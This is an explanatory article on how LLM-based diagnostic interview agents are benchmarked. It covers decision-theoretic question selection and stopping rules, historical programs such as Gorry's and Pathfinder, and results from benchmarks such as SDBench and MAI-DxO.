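# Benchmarking medical question-asking agents: how interview strategy and stopping rules affect diagnostic accuracy

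## What a diagnostic interview agent has to decide

A diagnostic interview agent is a computer program that questions a patient about a health problem and then lists the diseases most likely to explain it. Clinicians call this questioning "taking a history", and the history is the resulting record of questions and answers. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) cite a belief that doctors in some settings reach 60–80% of diagnoses from the history alone. Their system, AMIE, interviews patients by text chat and, like most such agents today, runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. AMIE can therefore phrase its own questions and read answers in ordinary language, whereas many older systems picked from a fixed list of symptoms.

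Researchers usually evaluate these agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known diagnoses and a rule for scoring the agent's answers. The main result tends to be a single number, the share of cases the agent got right. That number depends on at least three abilities: choosing questions, judging when to stop asking, and interpreting the patient's replies.

### The interview as a loop

In an invented case, a 52-year-old woman writes that she has been short of breath for two days. The agent knows only her age, sex and main complaint. She has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. She had knee surgery three weeks ago, and her left calf is swollen. She mentions neither because she sees no connection between her leg and her breathing.

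From here the interview runs as a loop:

1. The agent takes stock of what it knows so far.
2. It chooses a question. The rule or learned behaviour behind this choice is its interview strategy.
3. The patient answers, and the exchange joins the history.
4. The agent revises its differential diagnosis, the list of diseases it still considers possible, usually in order of probability.
5. It decides whether to ask again, in which case it returns to step 2, or to end the interview. The rule or learned behaviour behind this decision is its stopping rule.
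6. Once it stops, it gives its final ranked list.

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for question-asking models, describes the same process in symbols. The patient's full record is a set of facts K, of which the agent starts with k₀ (typically age, sex and main complaint). At turn t it asks a question qₜ, the answer rₜ reveals part of the record, and the agent's knowledge grows to Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ ∪ rₜ. Some subset of the record, K*, is enough for a diagnosis. The agent cannot see K*, so it cannot be sure how much information it still lacks.

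*Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* treats the differential as a probability distribution that changes with each new piece of information. To illustrate step 4 with made-up figures, suppose the agent starts at 40% for pneumonia, 30% for asthma, 20% for heart failure and 10% for pulmonary embolism. It asks whether the woman has had an operation in the past month, a question to which 25% of patients with an embolism would say yes, compared with 2% of patients with any of the other three diseases. She says yes. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a "yes" gives 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 for embolism and 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the other three together. The probability of embolism is now 0.025 / 0.043, or about 58%. If she had said no, it would have fallen only from 10% to about 8%.

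A question about tiredness would have changed the list very little, because all four diseases can cause it. In decision theory, expected information gain measures this difference between questions. It is the average amount by which a question is predicted to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis.

Few language models do this arithmetic explicitly. In the simplest design, one prompt tells the model to either ask a question or answer, and any differential stays implicit. Li and colleagues also build a modular version, with separate steps for assessing the patient, checking confidence, writing the question, adding the reply to the record and deciding. They say that the model "abstains" when it lacks confidence and asks another question, whereas other papers usually use the word to mean ending a case without a diagnosis.

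A diagnostic interview agent has to decide when to stop asking questions. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes human diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians keep asking themselves whether they have collected enough information. They need to reduce uncertainty only enough to make a good decision about what to do next, and how much is enough depends on the harm of waiting and the harm of treating wrongly. The report gives pulmonary embolism as an example of a disease that does serious damage if doctors miss it early, so they should act on it even when they are less certain. Evaluations add a cruder limit called the turn budget, which is the largest number of questions or turns the agent may use.

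### Asking the patient and ordering a test

A doctor who suspected an embolism would do more than ask questions. The National Academies separate the interview from the physical examination and from diagnostic testing. The three differ in burden and reliability. A scan doesn't depend on the patient's memory or her idea of what matters, as her answers do, but it takes time and money and may carry some risk.

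Benchmarks differ in how they separate questions from examinations and tests. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022), a large set of synthetic patients, covers the questioning a doctor does to narrow the differential before turning to medical exams. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the agent can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. It gets physical examination findings by asking, but it must order tests explicitly ("CBC", a complete blood count, rather than "blood work"), and they add to a running bill. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026), a simulated patient answers questions about symptoms and past illness, and a separate "reporter" returns examination and laboratory results.

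Whether an agent can order tests affects what its score means. An agent that can order a CT scan of the lung arteries may find the woman's clot even after a poor interview, while one that can only ask questions needs information about her knee or calf.

### Simulated patients and the two settings

Most of these evaluations use a simulated patient, a program that answers the agent's questions from a case file and is usually a second language model. Case files leave a lot out, so the designers must decide how the program responds when the agent asks about something missing. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) has the simulated patient express uncertainty. Nori and colleagues tried the reply "Not Available" but noticed that it gave the agent a hint that it was pursuing the wrong diagnosis, so their program now makes up a finding that fits the rest of the case.

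In the interactive setting, the agent sees only the opening complaint and the answers to its questions. In the full-information setting, the model receives the whole case at once and only has to diagnose it. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) run both settings on the same cases with the same scorer in *CLIMB*, a benchmark of patients who may have several diseases at once. They allow 20 question turns in the interactive setting. Li and colleagues add a minimal-information baseline, in which the model must answer from the patient's age, sex and main complaint without asking any questions.

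The gap between the two settings measures how much accuracy a model loses when it must obtain the facts itself, but it does not show what causes the loss. Some of it may be due to the format, since a long chat is harder to read than a tidy case summary.

### Scoring the final list

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is first on the agent's final list. Top-k accuracy is the share in which it is among the first k. If the patient has a pulmonary embolism and the agent lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and asthma, in that order, the case is a miss for top-1 and a hit for top-3. Which measure matters more depends on who reads the list. A physician who sees embolism in second place may well order the scan, but a patient at home may read only the first diagnosis.

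Scoring also requires deciding when two names mean the same disease. Nori and colleagues have a language model grade each diagnosis on a five-point scale and accept a four or a five, reasoning that treatment would stay largely the same at those scores. Some benchmarks don't require a ranked list. Li and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, and Kesmen and colleagues score the whole set of diseases the agent names.

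### Four ways to miss the clot

Suppose the agent puts pneumonia first and leaves embolism off the list. Several quite different interviews could have ended there.

The agent may never have asked the key question. It may have asked about cough, fever, smoking and childhood asthma, all reasonable for a breathless patient, but not about operations or the patient's legs. Mohamed and colleagues, who sorted failed interviews by hand, call this insufficient elicitation. In one of their examples, the patient has heart failure and the agent may never ask whether they get breathless lying down.

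An agent can also ask about the relevant symptom and get an unhelpful answer. When it asks about trouble with her legs, the woman replies that they always ache by the evening, which is true but doesn't help with the diagnosis. *Think Like a Doctor (2026)* describes a patient with appendicitis who misleadingly placed the pain in the upper part of the stomach. It is hard to tell whether the agent is to blame in such cases. A more specific follow-up, such as whether one calf is bigger than the other, might have produced a useful answer, but the patient may not know, and a simulated patient can only draw on what its case file and instructions allow.

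The agent may also have stopped too soon. The woman mentions a cough and a slight temperature, and after four questions the agent settles on pneumonia, although it had plenty of turns left and would have asked about operations next. Clinicians call this premature closure. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes a related error, search satisficing, which means ending the search once a plausible explanation has turned up. However, a short interview is not always a mistake. Mohamed and colleagues record any interview that ends before the turn budget runs out as early termination, so their measure does not distinguish an agent that found the clot in six questions from one that guessed after four.

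Finally, the evidence may have been there and the agent misread it. The history contains the operation, the swollen calf and a sharp pain on breathing in, and pneumonia still comes out on top, perhaps because the agent put the calf down to the knee surgery. Mohamed and colleagues also describe milder forms, in which the agent has heard enough but hedges, or names a broad syndrome where the case supports a specific disease. (They have a further category for runs that never produce a usable diagnosis at all. That is closer to a malfunction than to an error of judgement.)

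Much of this scheme predates language models. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) Taxonomy* (2023) sorts clinicians' errors by where they arise, with separate headings for history, examination and tests. Under history, it distinguishes failing to elicit a critical fact, misinterpreting or overlooking it, and failing to weigh it properly. The taxonomy goes back to Schiff and colleagues' study of 583 physician-reported errors, summarised in PSNet's *Diagnostic error in medicine* (2014). The taxonomy has no separate entry for stopping too soon, possibly because a doctor can often see the patient again, whereas a benchmark interview cannot be resumed.

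Faults in the stopping rule and the interview strategy overlap in practice, because an agent that stops after four questions also leaves every later question unasked. One way to tell them apart is to make the agent continue. If it never asked a patient with a cough about past operations but soon does so, the stopping rule was at fault. If it spends ten more turns on the cough, the interview strategy was at fault.

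### Why one accuracy score cannot separate them

All these interviews score zero. Correct answers are just as ambiguous, because an agent can name the right disease with little evidence, for instance by guessing the most common one.

A little arithmetic shows how much one number can conceal. Let c be the share of cases in which the history ends up containing the decisive evidence, r the share of those that the agent then diagnoses correctly, and g its success rate when the evidence is missing. Its accuracy is

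c × r + (1 − c) × g.

Two hypothetical agents could tie on a leaderboard at 60% accuracy and still need different improvements. The first obtains the evidence in 50% of cases and reads it correctly 90% of the time. When it lacks the evidence, it guesses right 30% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. The second obtains the evidence in 80% of cases, reads it correctly 70% of the time and guesses right 20% of the time without it, which gives 0.56 + 0.04 = 60%. The first agent needs to get more information from its patients, while the second should get better at diagnosing from the information it already obtains.

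Kesmen and colleagues call the two sides evidence acquisition and decoding. Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *MedDDC-Eval*, point out that a strong diagnostic model can make up for an incomplete history and a weak one can fail to use a detailed history. They therefore use one shared model to interpret every agent's interviews, so that differences in decoding don't affect the comparison. The quantity c still doesn't distinguish between a question the agent never asked, an answer too vague to use and an interview that ended too early.

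## What decision theory says about the next question and when to stop

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between actions when their results are uncertain. In a diagnostic interview, the possible actions are asking a particular question, which takes at least a little of the patient's time, and ending the interview. An agent could work out the best action if it knew how common each disease is, how often patients with each disease give each answer, and how much harm each wrong diagnosis does. Few agents have had all these numbers, but the theory is still useful because it gives separate definitions of a good question, a good time to stop and a correct interpretation of the answers.

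### Updating the differential

The arithmetic that moved pulmonary embolism from 10% to 58% in the earlier example was Bayes' rule. For diseases D₁ to Dₙ and an answer a,

P(Dᵢ | a) = P(a | Dᵢ) × P(Dᵢ) / Σⱼ P(a | Dⱼ) × P(Dⱼ).

P(Dᵢ) is the prior, the probability of the disease before the answer, and P(a | Dᵢ) is the probability that a patient with that disease gives that answer. The denominator is the overall probability of the answer, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. These become the priors for the next question. Szolovits (1995) points out in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics* that updating after each answer lets a program reason about what to ask next.

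He also gives the rule in terms of odds. The odds of a disease after an answer are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that answer from a patient with the disease divided by the chance of it from a patient without the disease. An answer with a ratio near one barely changes the odds.

### What a question is worth

Entropy measures how uncertain a differential is:

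H(D) = −Σᵢ P(Dᵢ) × log₂ P(Dᵢ).

It is zero when one disease is certain, one bit when two are equally likely and about 1.58 bits when three are. The expected information gain of a question q is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each answer weighted by its probability:

IG(q) = H(D) − Σₐ P(a) × H(D | a).

Suppose a breathless patient has a viral infection (60%), pneumonia (30%) or a pulmonary embolism (10%), and the agent can ask about fever or about a swollen leg. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance of a "yes" to the fever question is 0.6 with a viral infection, 0.9 with pneumonia and 0.2 with an embolism. For the leg question it is 0.05, 0.05 and 0.6. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

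| | Chance of this answer | Viral infection | Pneumonia | Embolism | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.2955 |
| Fever: yes | 65% | 55.4% | 41.5% | 3.1% | 1.1531 |
| Fever: no | 35% | 68.6% | 8.6% | 22.9% | 1.1637 |
| Swollen leg: yes | 10.5% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 57.1% | 1.3788 |
| Swollen leg: no | 89.5% | 63.7% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 1.1407 |

The gain from the fever question is 1.2955 − (0.65 × 1.1531 + 0.35 × 1.1637), or 0.139 bits. The leg question gains 0.130 bits, so an agent that maximises information gain would ask about fever first. Part of the reason is that a "yes" to the leg question raises the entropy by moving embolism from a distant third to the most likely diagnosis.

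However, the fever question cannot improve the agent's top-1 accuracy. Viral infection is the most likely diagnosis before the question and after either answer, so the agent names it whatever the patient says and is right 60% of the time. The leg question can change the diagnosis. Out of 1,000 such patients, 105 would say yes, and 60 of them have an embolism. The other 895 would say no, and 570 of them have a viral infection. By naming the most likely disease after each answer, the agent diagnoses 630 patients correctly instead of 600.

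Value of information captures this difference. If U(d) is the expected utility of decision d, meaning its average payoff given what the agent currently believes, then

VOI(q) = Σₐ P(a) × max_d U(d | a) − max_d U(d).

A question has value only if some answer to it would change the best decision. The fever question does not raise expected top-1 accuracy, while the leg question raises it by 0.03.

These values depend on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that missing an embolism counts as ten units of loss and any other error counts as one. If the agent had to make a diagnosis before asking anything, it should now name embolism, which has an expected loss of 0.9, compared with 1.3 for viral infection. A "yes" to the fever question would make viral infection the best choice again, so that question is now worth 0.16 units. The leg question is worth 0.17.

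The information gains are the same in both versions because the formula contains no losses. Ignoring losses is a weakness, but it also makes information gain convenient, because nobody has to assign a loss to a missed embolism. Information gain may also favour questions that change no decision now but make a later question decisive. Some language-model agents use it too, and they have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

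### Rules for ending the interview

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, such as ten questions for every patient. This makes agents easy to compare, but a patient with an obvious cold has to answer as many questions as one whose breathlessness is hard to explain.

A posterior threshold ends the interview once the leading disease reaches a set probability. In the example, viral infection already has a probability of 60%, so a threshold of 0.60 would end the interview before the first question, and the agent would never find out about the leg. Even if it did ask and the patient said no, the probability of embolism would still be 4.5%, which is not negligible for a disease that can kill. The threshold depends only on the probability of the leading disease, not on how dangerous the others are.

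Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens (1972), in *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis*, used a threshold of 0.90 in a program that interviewed patients at a hospital's admission clinic. It covered 134 diseases and 320 questions, and the average patient finished in under ten minutes. The program also had a second stopping rule. It stopped trying to separate the two leading diseases when no remaining question was at least 1.2 times as likely to get a "yes" in one disease as in the other. It could then print both diseases if their probabilities were high enough. This rule avoids a problem with using a threshold alone, where an agent can keep asking long after the useful questions have run out. Warner and colleagues reported no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how well the two rules worked.

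The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations and stops when the product rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. If α is the tolerated chance of wrongly accepting the first hypothesis and β the tolerated chance of wrongly rejecting it, the limits are roughly (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). If α and β are both 5%, the limits are about 19 and 1/19.

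A swollen leg is 12 times as likely with an embolism as with a viral infection, and the absence of fever is twice as likely. A patient with a swollen leg and no fever therefore scores 12 × 2 = 24, and the test stops in favour of embolism. A patient with a fever and no swelling scores about 0.14, so the test continues.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Their proof applies to independent observations of the same kind, such as items from a production line, but an interviewer has a limited stock of different questions and usually more than two diseases to consider. The basic test also leaves out how common the diseases are. Viral infection was initially six times as likely as embolism, so a score of 24 makes embolism only four times as likely as viral infection.

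In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) linked the decision to stop testing to the decision to treat. They derived two threshold probabilities of disease, and a doctor should test only when the patient's probability falls between them. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher "test-treatment" threshold.

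The derivation is short. Let p be the probability of the disease, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. If no test exists, treatment is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when p is above H/(B + H). Now add a test that is positive in a share s of patients with the disease and a share f of those without it, and that carries a risk or cost R of its own. Comparing "test, then treat if positive" with the two alternatives gives

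testing threshold = (f × H + R) / (f × H + s × B)

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f) × H − R) / ((1 − f) × H + (1 − s) × B).

With invented values of B = 9, H = 1, s = 0.9, f = 0.05 and R = 0.05, the thresholds are about 1.2% for testing and 49% for treating without a test. The patient whose leg is not swollen has a 4.5% probability of embolism and should therefore have the test, even though viral infection is the most likely diagnosis at 64%. The patient with the swollen leg, at 57%, should be treated without testing. An agent that stops at "viral infection" after a "no" would usually be counted as correct on top-1 accuracy, but it would have skipped the embolism test, which was the most important step.

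The most general rule is to stop when no remaining question has an expected benefit greater than the burden of asking it. If a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 100 units, the leg question is worth 3 units under top-1 scoring, so the agent should ask it only if the burden is less than 3 units. The fever question is worth nothing, so the agent should skip it if asking is any burden. The rule is elegant because one calculation both picks the next question and ends the interview, but someone has to express a patient's time and a wrong diagnosis in the same unit.

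### Gorry and Barnett's sequential diagnosis

In the 1960s G. Anthony Gorry, then a doctoral student at MIT, built a program around this last rule. Gorry (1967), in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, gave it a list of diseases with their prior probabilities, the chance of each finding in each disease, the cost of each test and a cost lᵢⱼ for diagnosing disease i in a patient who has disease j. "Test" here includes asking the patient a question. The expected loss of stopping is

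L = minᵢ Σⱼ lᵢⱼ × Pⱼ,

the loss from the least costly diagnosis given the current probabilities. For each test, the program works out L after every possible result, averages these values and adds the cost of the test. It then takes whichever option has the lowest total, and if that option is to stop, it gives its diagnosis.

Gorry and Barnett presented the method to physicians in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (1968). Their program kept the knowledge about diseases, the "inference function" that interprets findings, and the "test selection function" separate, so a researcher could change one without changing the others. A second paper from that year, *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis*, covers the method's use for congenital heart disease.

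In a commentary on the first paper, Borst (1999) describes a version of the program with 35 diseases and 57 signs and symptoms. Borst calculated that the program gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.69 for diseases with more than ten test cases and 0.26 for the rest. He thought the difference might be due to chance or to better knowledge of the more common diseases. Gorry and Barnett argued that any measure of diagnostic performance should combine the cost of testing with the cost of misdiagnosis. Most current benchmarks still report accuracy without such a measure.

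Gorry's doctoral thesis, *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1967), contains an early comparison of the interactive and full-information settings. Gorry ran the program on nine real heart cases, starting each with the results of seven tests. The program asked for 5.8 more on average, whereas collecting every finding took 33 tests. It ranked the true disease first in three cases when it chose its tests and in three when it had all the findings. Nine cases are too few to show that using fewer tests didn't reduce accuracy. In one case, the true disease had a probability of 20% with the full findings, but less than the 1% needed to appear on the list after the shorter sequence. Still, the low score in both settings suggests that the program's main problem was interpreting findings, which better questions would not have fixed.

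In another experiment, Gorry set the harm of missing some bone tumours much higher than that of missing others. In one simulated case, the program diagnosed a tumour with a probability of 24% instead of one with 76%, because missing the first would have done far more harm. The patient had the second, so top-1 accuracy would count the diagnosis as an error, although it was the best decision given the harms Gorry had set.

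Many of Gorry's cases came from what he called a generator, an early form of simulated patient. It picked a disease at random, drew findings from the diagnostic program's own probability table and answered each request for a test. This let him run many cases easily. But because the program and its simulated patients used the same table, these runs could not show whether the table was wrong.

### Pathfinder

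Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall that Gorry himself turned away from the older probabilistic methods in the early 1970s. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California, who began the Pathfinder project in 1983, also tried other ways of handling uncertainty before returning to probability. In *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) describe the resulting program, which helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. It covers more than 60 diseases and 130 features, most of which the pathologist looks for under a microscope.

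The pathologist enters a few features and Pathfinder shows a ranked differential. On request, it recommends the features that would narrow the list most for their cost. It also graphs how strongly each possible finding would favor one of the two leading diseases over the other. The process ends when one disease remains, when there is nothing left to observe or when the pathologist decides that further observations aren't worth their cost. In one demonstration, four features narrow the list to the early phase of AIDS.

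Pathfinder also stores a utility for each combination of true disease and diagnosis. Misdiagnosing Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, as mononucleosis is often fatal, whereas some other mistakes lead only to a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics. Heckerman and colleagues took these utilities from Nathwani, the project's main pathology expert, but they believed the utilities should reflect the patient's preferences. In their example, mononucleosis has a probability of 90% and Hodgkin's disease 10%. Some patients would want the harsh cancer treatment at once, and others would rather wait for clearer signs.

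Their solution was to have the program recommend observations but not a final diagnosis. They argue that patients' preferences affect only the diagnosis. That may be true of Pathfinder, but not in general. In the fever example, the question went from worthless to useful when a missed embolism was assumed to do more harm.

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* found the program's diagnoses as good as those of the expert who supplied its knowledge. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Daphne Koller compare two versions. The simpler one, which treats findings as independent, agreed with an expert panel in 47 of 53 cases, and a later one that represents links between findings agreed in 50. The difference is only three cases, and it concerns how the program interpreted findings, not how well it chose them.

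### Where the calculations go wrong

Gorry's program usually looked only one test ahead, which can make it stop too early. Suppose disease A has a probability of 70% and disease B 30%, and the agent can ask two questions. Patients with B answer yes to each question 60% of the time, and patients with A 30% of the time. One yes is not enough to put B ahead, so neither question alone can change the diagnosis, and an agent that looks one question ahead stops. But two yeses do put B ahead, so asking both questions would raise top-1 accuracy from 70% to 74.5%.

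Gorry saw something similar when he assigned a very high loss to missing one tumour and made that tumour hard to rule out. The program diagnosed it in all seven simulated cases, after few tests and while several other tumours were still quite likely. He thought the program stopped early because no single test was likely to change the expected loss much, and noted that it never evaluated several tests together.

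The obvious remedy is to look further ahead, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. With 20 yes-or-no questions, there are about 60 million sequences of five questions and answers. Gorry therefore let the user set how many steps the program looked ahead, and exclude tests relevant only to unlikely diseases. Another shortcut is to score the state after each answer by its entropy, as Szolovits says one of Gorry's programs did. An agent can then credit a question for reducing uncertainty, even if no answer to it would change the diagnosis yet. In the two-disease example, both questions have a positive information gain.

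Shortcuts in choosing tests can cause errors. Gorry tried setting aside any test that didn't look worthwhile at that step and reconsidering it only when the program was about to stop. This cut the computation by about 40%, but in one bone tumour case the program's final probability for the true disease was 26% instead of 78%. He compared the program with this shortcut to a diagnostician who seizes on a first impression and gives it up reluctantly.

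A second source of error is the assumption of conditional independence, that once the disease is known, one answer gives no information about another. The assumption lets a program multiply likelihoods together, but it is often false. Suppose the patient with the swollen leg also says that her calf hurts. If the agent gives this answer the same probabilities as the swelling and treats the two as independent, the probability of embolism rises from 57% to 94%. If the pain is only an effect of the swelling, the probability should stay at 57%. With a threshold of 90%, the agent would stop because it had counted the same evidence twice.

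The practical effect of this is less clear. *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979) reviewed 58 studies of such programs. It cites Norusis and Jacquez's argument that even small dependencies between symptoms lead to substantially more errors. It also cites a comparison of ten statistical methods on the same data, in which accuracy differed by 13%. The comparison's author thought this difference was minor next to the effects of other factors, and Rogers and colleagues suspected that the number and type of diseases explained most of the variation between studies.

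Designers have dealt with dependence between findings in several ways. Warner and colleagues' program ignored the answer to a general question such as "any chest pain?" once the patient had answered follow-up questions about the pain. MEDAS, an emergency-room program described in *Abductive reasoning in multiple fault diagnosis* (Finin and Morris, 1989), counts only the first symptom it finds in a closely related group. A more complete solution is a belief network, a graph that records which findings depend on which others, so that the program can use the right joint probabilities. *Toward Normative Expert Systems Part II* (Heckerman and Nathwani) explains how Pathfinder uses one. The disadvantage is that someone has to supply many probabilities. Pathfinder has more than 14,000, most of them from expert judgement.

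All these rules also need calibrated probabilities. If an agent is well calibrated, the diagnoses it rates at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Gorry's heart program was not well calibrated, at least on his small sample. It ended three of the nine cases with one disease above 90% probability, and that disease was wrong in two of them. A 90% posterior threshold would have accepted all three. Modern agents that stop on a confidence score also depend on calibration, whatever method produces the score.

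Better data can improve accuracy. Rogers and colleagues cite a study in which a program reached 91.1% accuracy with probabilities from medical records and 82.2% with physicians' estimates. Another study found that subjective estimates worked just as well and cost less to collect, so records aren't always necessary. Warner and colleagues planned to keep correcting their table by storing each patient's answers with the diagnosis at discharge. Developers can also adjust an agent's probabilities against a separate set of cases with known diagnoses, but the adjustment may not work in a clinic with a different mix of patients, because the priors will differ.

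Experts' probability estimates depend on how the question is framed. According to Koller, Pathfinder's designers got better calibration by asking how likely one finding was in different diseases, instead of how likely different findings were in one disease. They also removed incorrect zero probabilities, because once a disease's probability is zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it, however strong the later evidence. Gorry gives the example of a patient with a bad cough and an unrelated sore ankle. If the table gives a sore ankle zero probability in every lung disease, that finding rules them all out. His program avoided this by sorting unrelated findings into separate groups and diagnosing one group at a time.

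A disease that isn't on the list cannot gain probability, because Bayes' rule divides 100% among the listed diseases even if none of them is right. Suppose the breathless patient has heart failure, which can also make legs swell. Heart failure isn't one of the agent's three diseases, so her "yes" still raises embolism to 57%. No further question can correct this, and the final probability can be high even when the right disease is missing from the list.

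One remedy is to add an entry for "something else". If it starts at 10% and 30% of the patients it covers have a swollen leg, a "yes" leaves embolism at 43% and "something else" at 24%, which might lead the agent to keep asking or refer the patient. But the 10% and 30% are guesses, and Szolovits notes that it is hard to estimate how likely "other" is or which symptoms it predicts. He also describes a "leak" term, a small fixed probability that a symptom appears without any of the listed causes, so the program doesn't have to attribute every symptom to a listed disease.

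## Results from full simulated interviews and how far to trust them

Researchers usually evaluate a language model agent as a whole, because it has no probability table like the one in Gorry's program, which a researcher could use to work out why the program had asked for a test. They let the agent question a simulated patient until it stops, then score its diagnosis. The result depends on the agent's abilities, but also on the program that plays the patient and the one that marks the diagnosis.

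### Exam questions turned into conversations

Medical licensing exams are an easy source of cases. A typical question describes a patient in one paragraph, called a vignette, and offers a few diagnoses to choose from. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) turned 2,000 vignettes into conversations, using a method they call CRAFT-MD. One language model plays the patient from the vignette, the model under test asks questions and makes a diagnosis, and another model grades the diagnosis.

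GPT-4, the strongest model tested and now several generations old, was correct about 82% of the time when it read the vignette and had options to choose from. Its accuracy fell to about 49% without the options, and to about 26% when it also had to obtain the facts through conversation. Removing the options therefore caused more than half of the total drop. The conversation accounts for the other 23 points, but the scores don't show which part of it caused the loss.

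*VivaBench* (2025) is closer to a full medical work-up. It turns 1,762 vignettes into something like medical students' oral exams, in which the agent has to ask for findings and choose investigations before it makes a diagnosis. Models again did worse than when they were given a well-described case. They often fixated on their first hypothesis or stopped too early, and they sometimes failed to check for dangerous conditions. It is hard to say how much each error lowered accuracy, because an agent that stopped too early might have given the same wrong diagnosis after ten more questions.

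### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

The best-known evaluation of this kind, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), uses much harder cases. Nori and colleagues built it from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive, and each runs to several pages. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a rare tumour.

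The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient, which often contain more than a complaint. In one case, a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and respiratory failure, and the opening also mentions shadows on his lung images and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. A doctor would have needed a scan and a blood test to find the last two.

A language model called the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) answers each of the agent's questions and test orders. It has the full case file, including the final diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians helped to write. It turns down vague requests and doesn't interpret results. If a particular test would settle the case, the gatekeeper gives the finding only when the agent orders that exact test.

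Each visit adds $300 to the agent's bill and covers any number of consecutive questions, but it ends when the agent orders a test. Test prices come from a list that a large US health system published in 2023. An agent that asks fifteen questions in a row is charged $300, while one that orders a blood test between two questions is charged $600 plus the price of the test. Because a long run of questions costs no more than a short one, the bill mostly measures testing and is a poor guide to whether the agent stopped questioning the patient at a sensible point.

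### The panel inside MAI-DxO

Nori and colleagues also built an agent for the benchmark, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO. It isn't a new language model. It is a set of instructions that makes an existing model play a panel of five doctors who discuss the case before each move:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
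- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could prove it wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The design is much like Gorry's program, but the probabilities are the language model's own estimates. The panel makes its diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold, so an overconfident model will stop too soon.

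MAI-DxO has five operating modes. In "instant answer" mode, it must diagnose from the opening sentences alone. In "question only" mode, it can question the patient but not order tests, so every case costs $300. The "budgeted" mode shows the panel its running costs and lets it cancel tests, while the "unconstrained" mode has no budget. In "ensemble" mode, several unconstrained panels work on the case separately, and another panel chooses the best of their diagnoses. The bill includes every test any panel ordered, with duplicates counted once.

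### What the 2025 runs found

These are the main results from the 2025 preprint. The AI agents worked through all 304 cases, and the physicians worked through the 56 most recent.

| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without reference materials | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
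| MAI-DxO with o3, unconstrained | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

OpenAI's o3 was among the strongest models available in mid-2025, but much stronger ones have since replaced it. Comparing o3 alone with o3 inside MAI-DxO is still useful because the underlying model is the same in both.

The panel mainly lowered o3's costs. In the unconstrained mode, costs fell by about 40% while accuracy rose by 3.3 points, or ten cases out of 304. Nori and colleagues found that this accuracy gain was not statistically significant, although the gain from the ensemble was. Weaker models benefited more. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points.

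Some of the saving may come from the instructions. The prompt for o3 alone tells it to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but doesn't mention money, whereas MAI-DxO has a role devoted to it. Working out how much of the saving needs a panel would require an extra baseline, in which o3 works alone with one added sentence about keeping costs down.

One case shows how a better question can improve a diagnosis and lower its cost. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO raised the possibility in the first round that he had swallowed something toxic on the ward. It asked him about hand sanitizer, he admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, for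 a total cost of $795.

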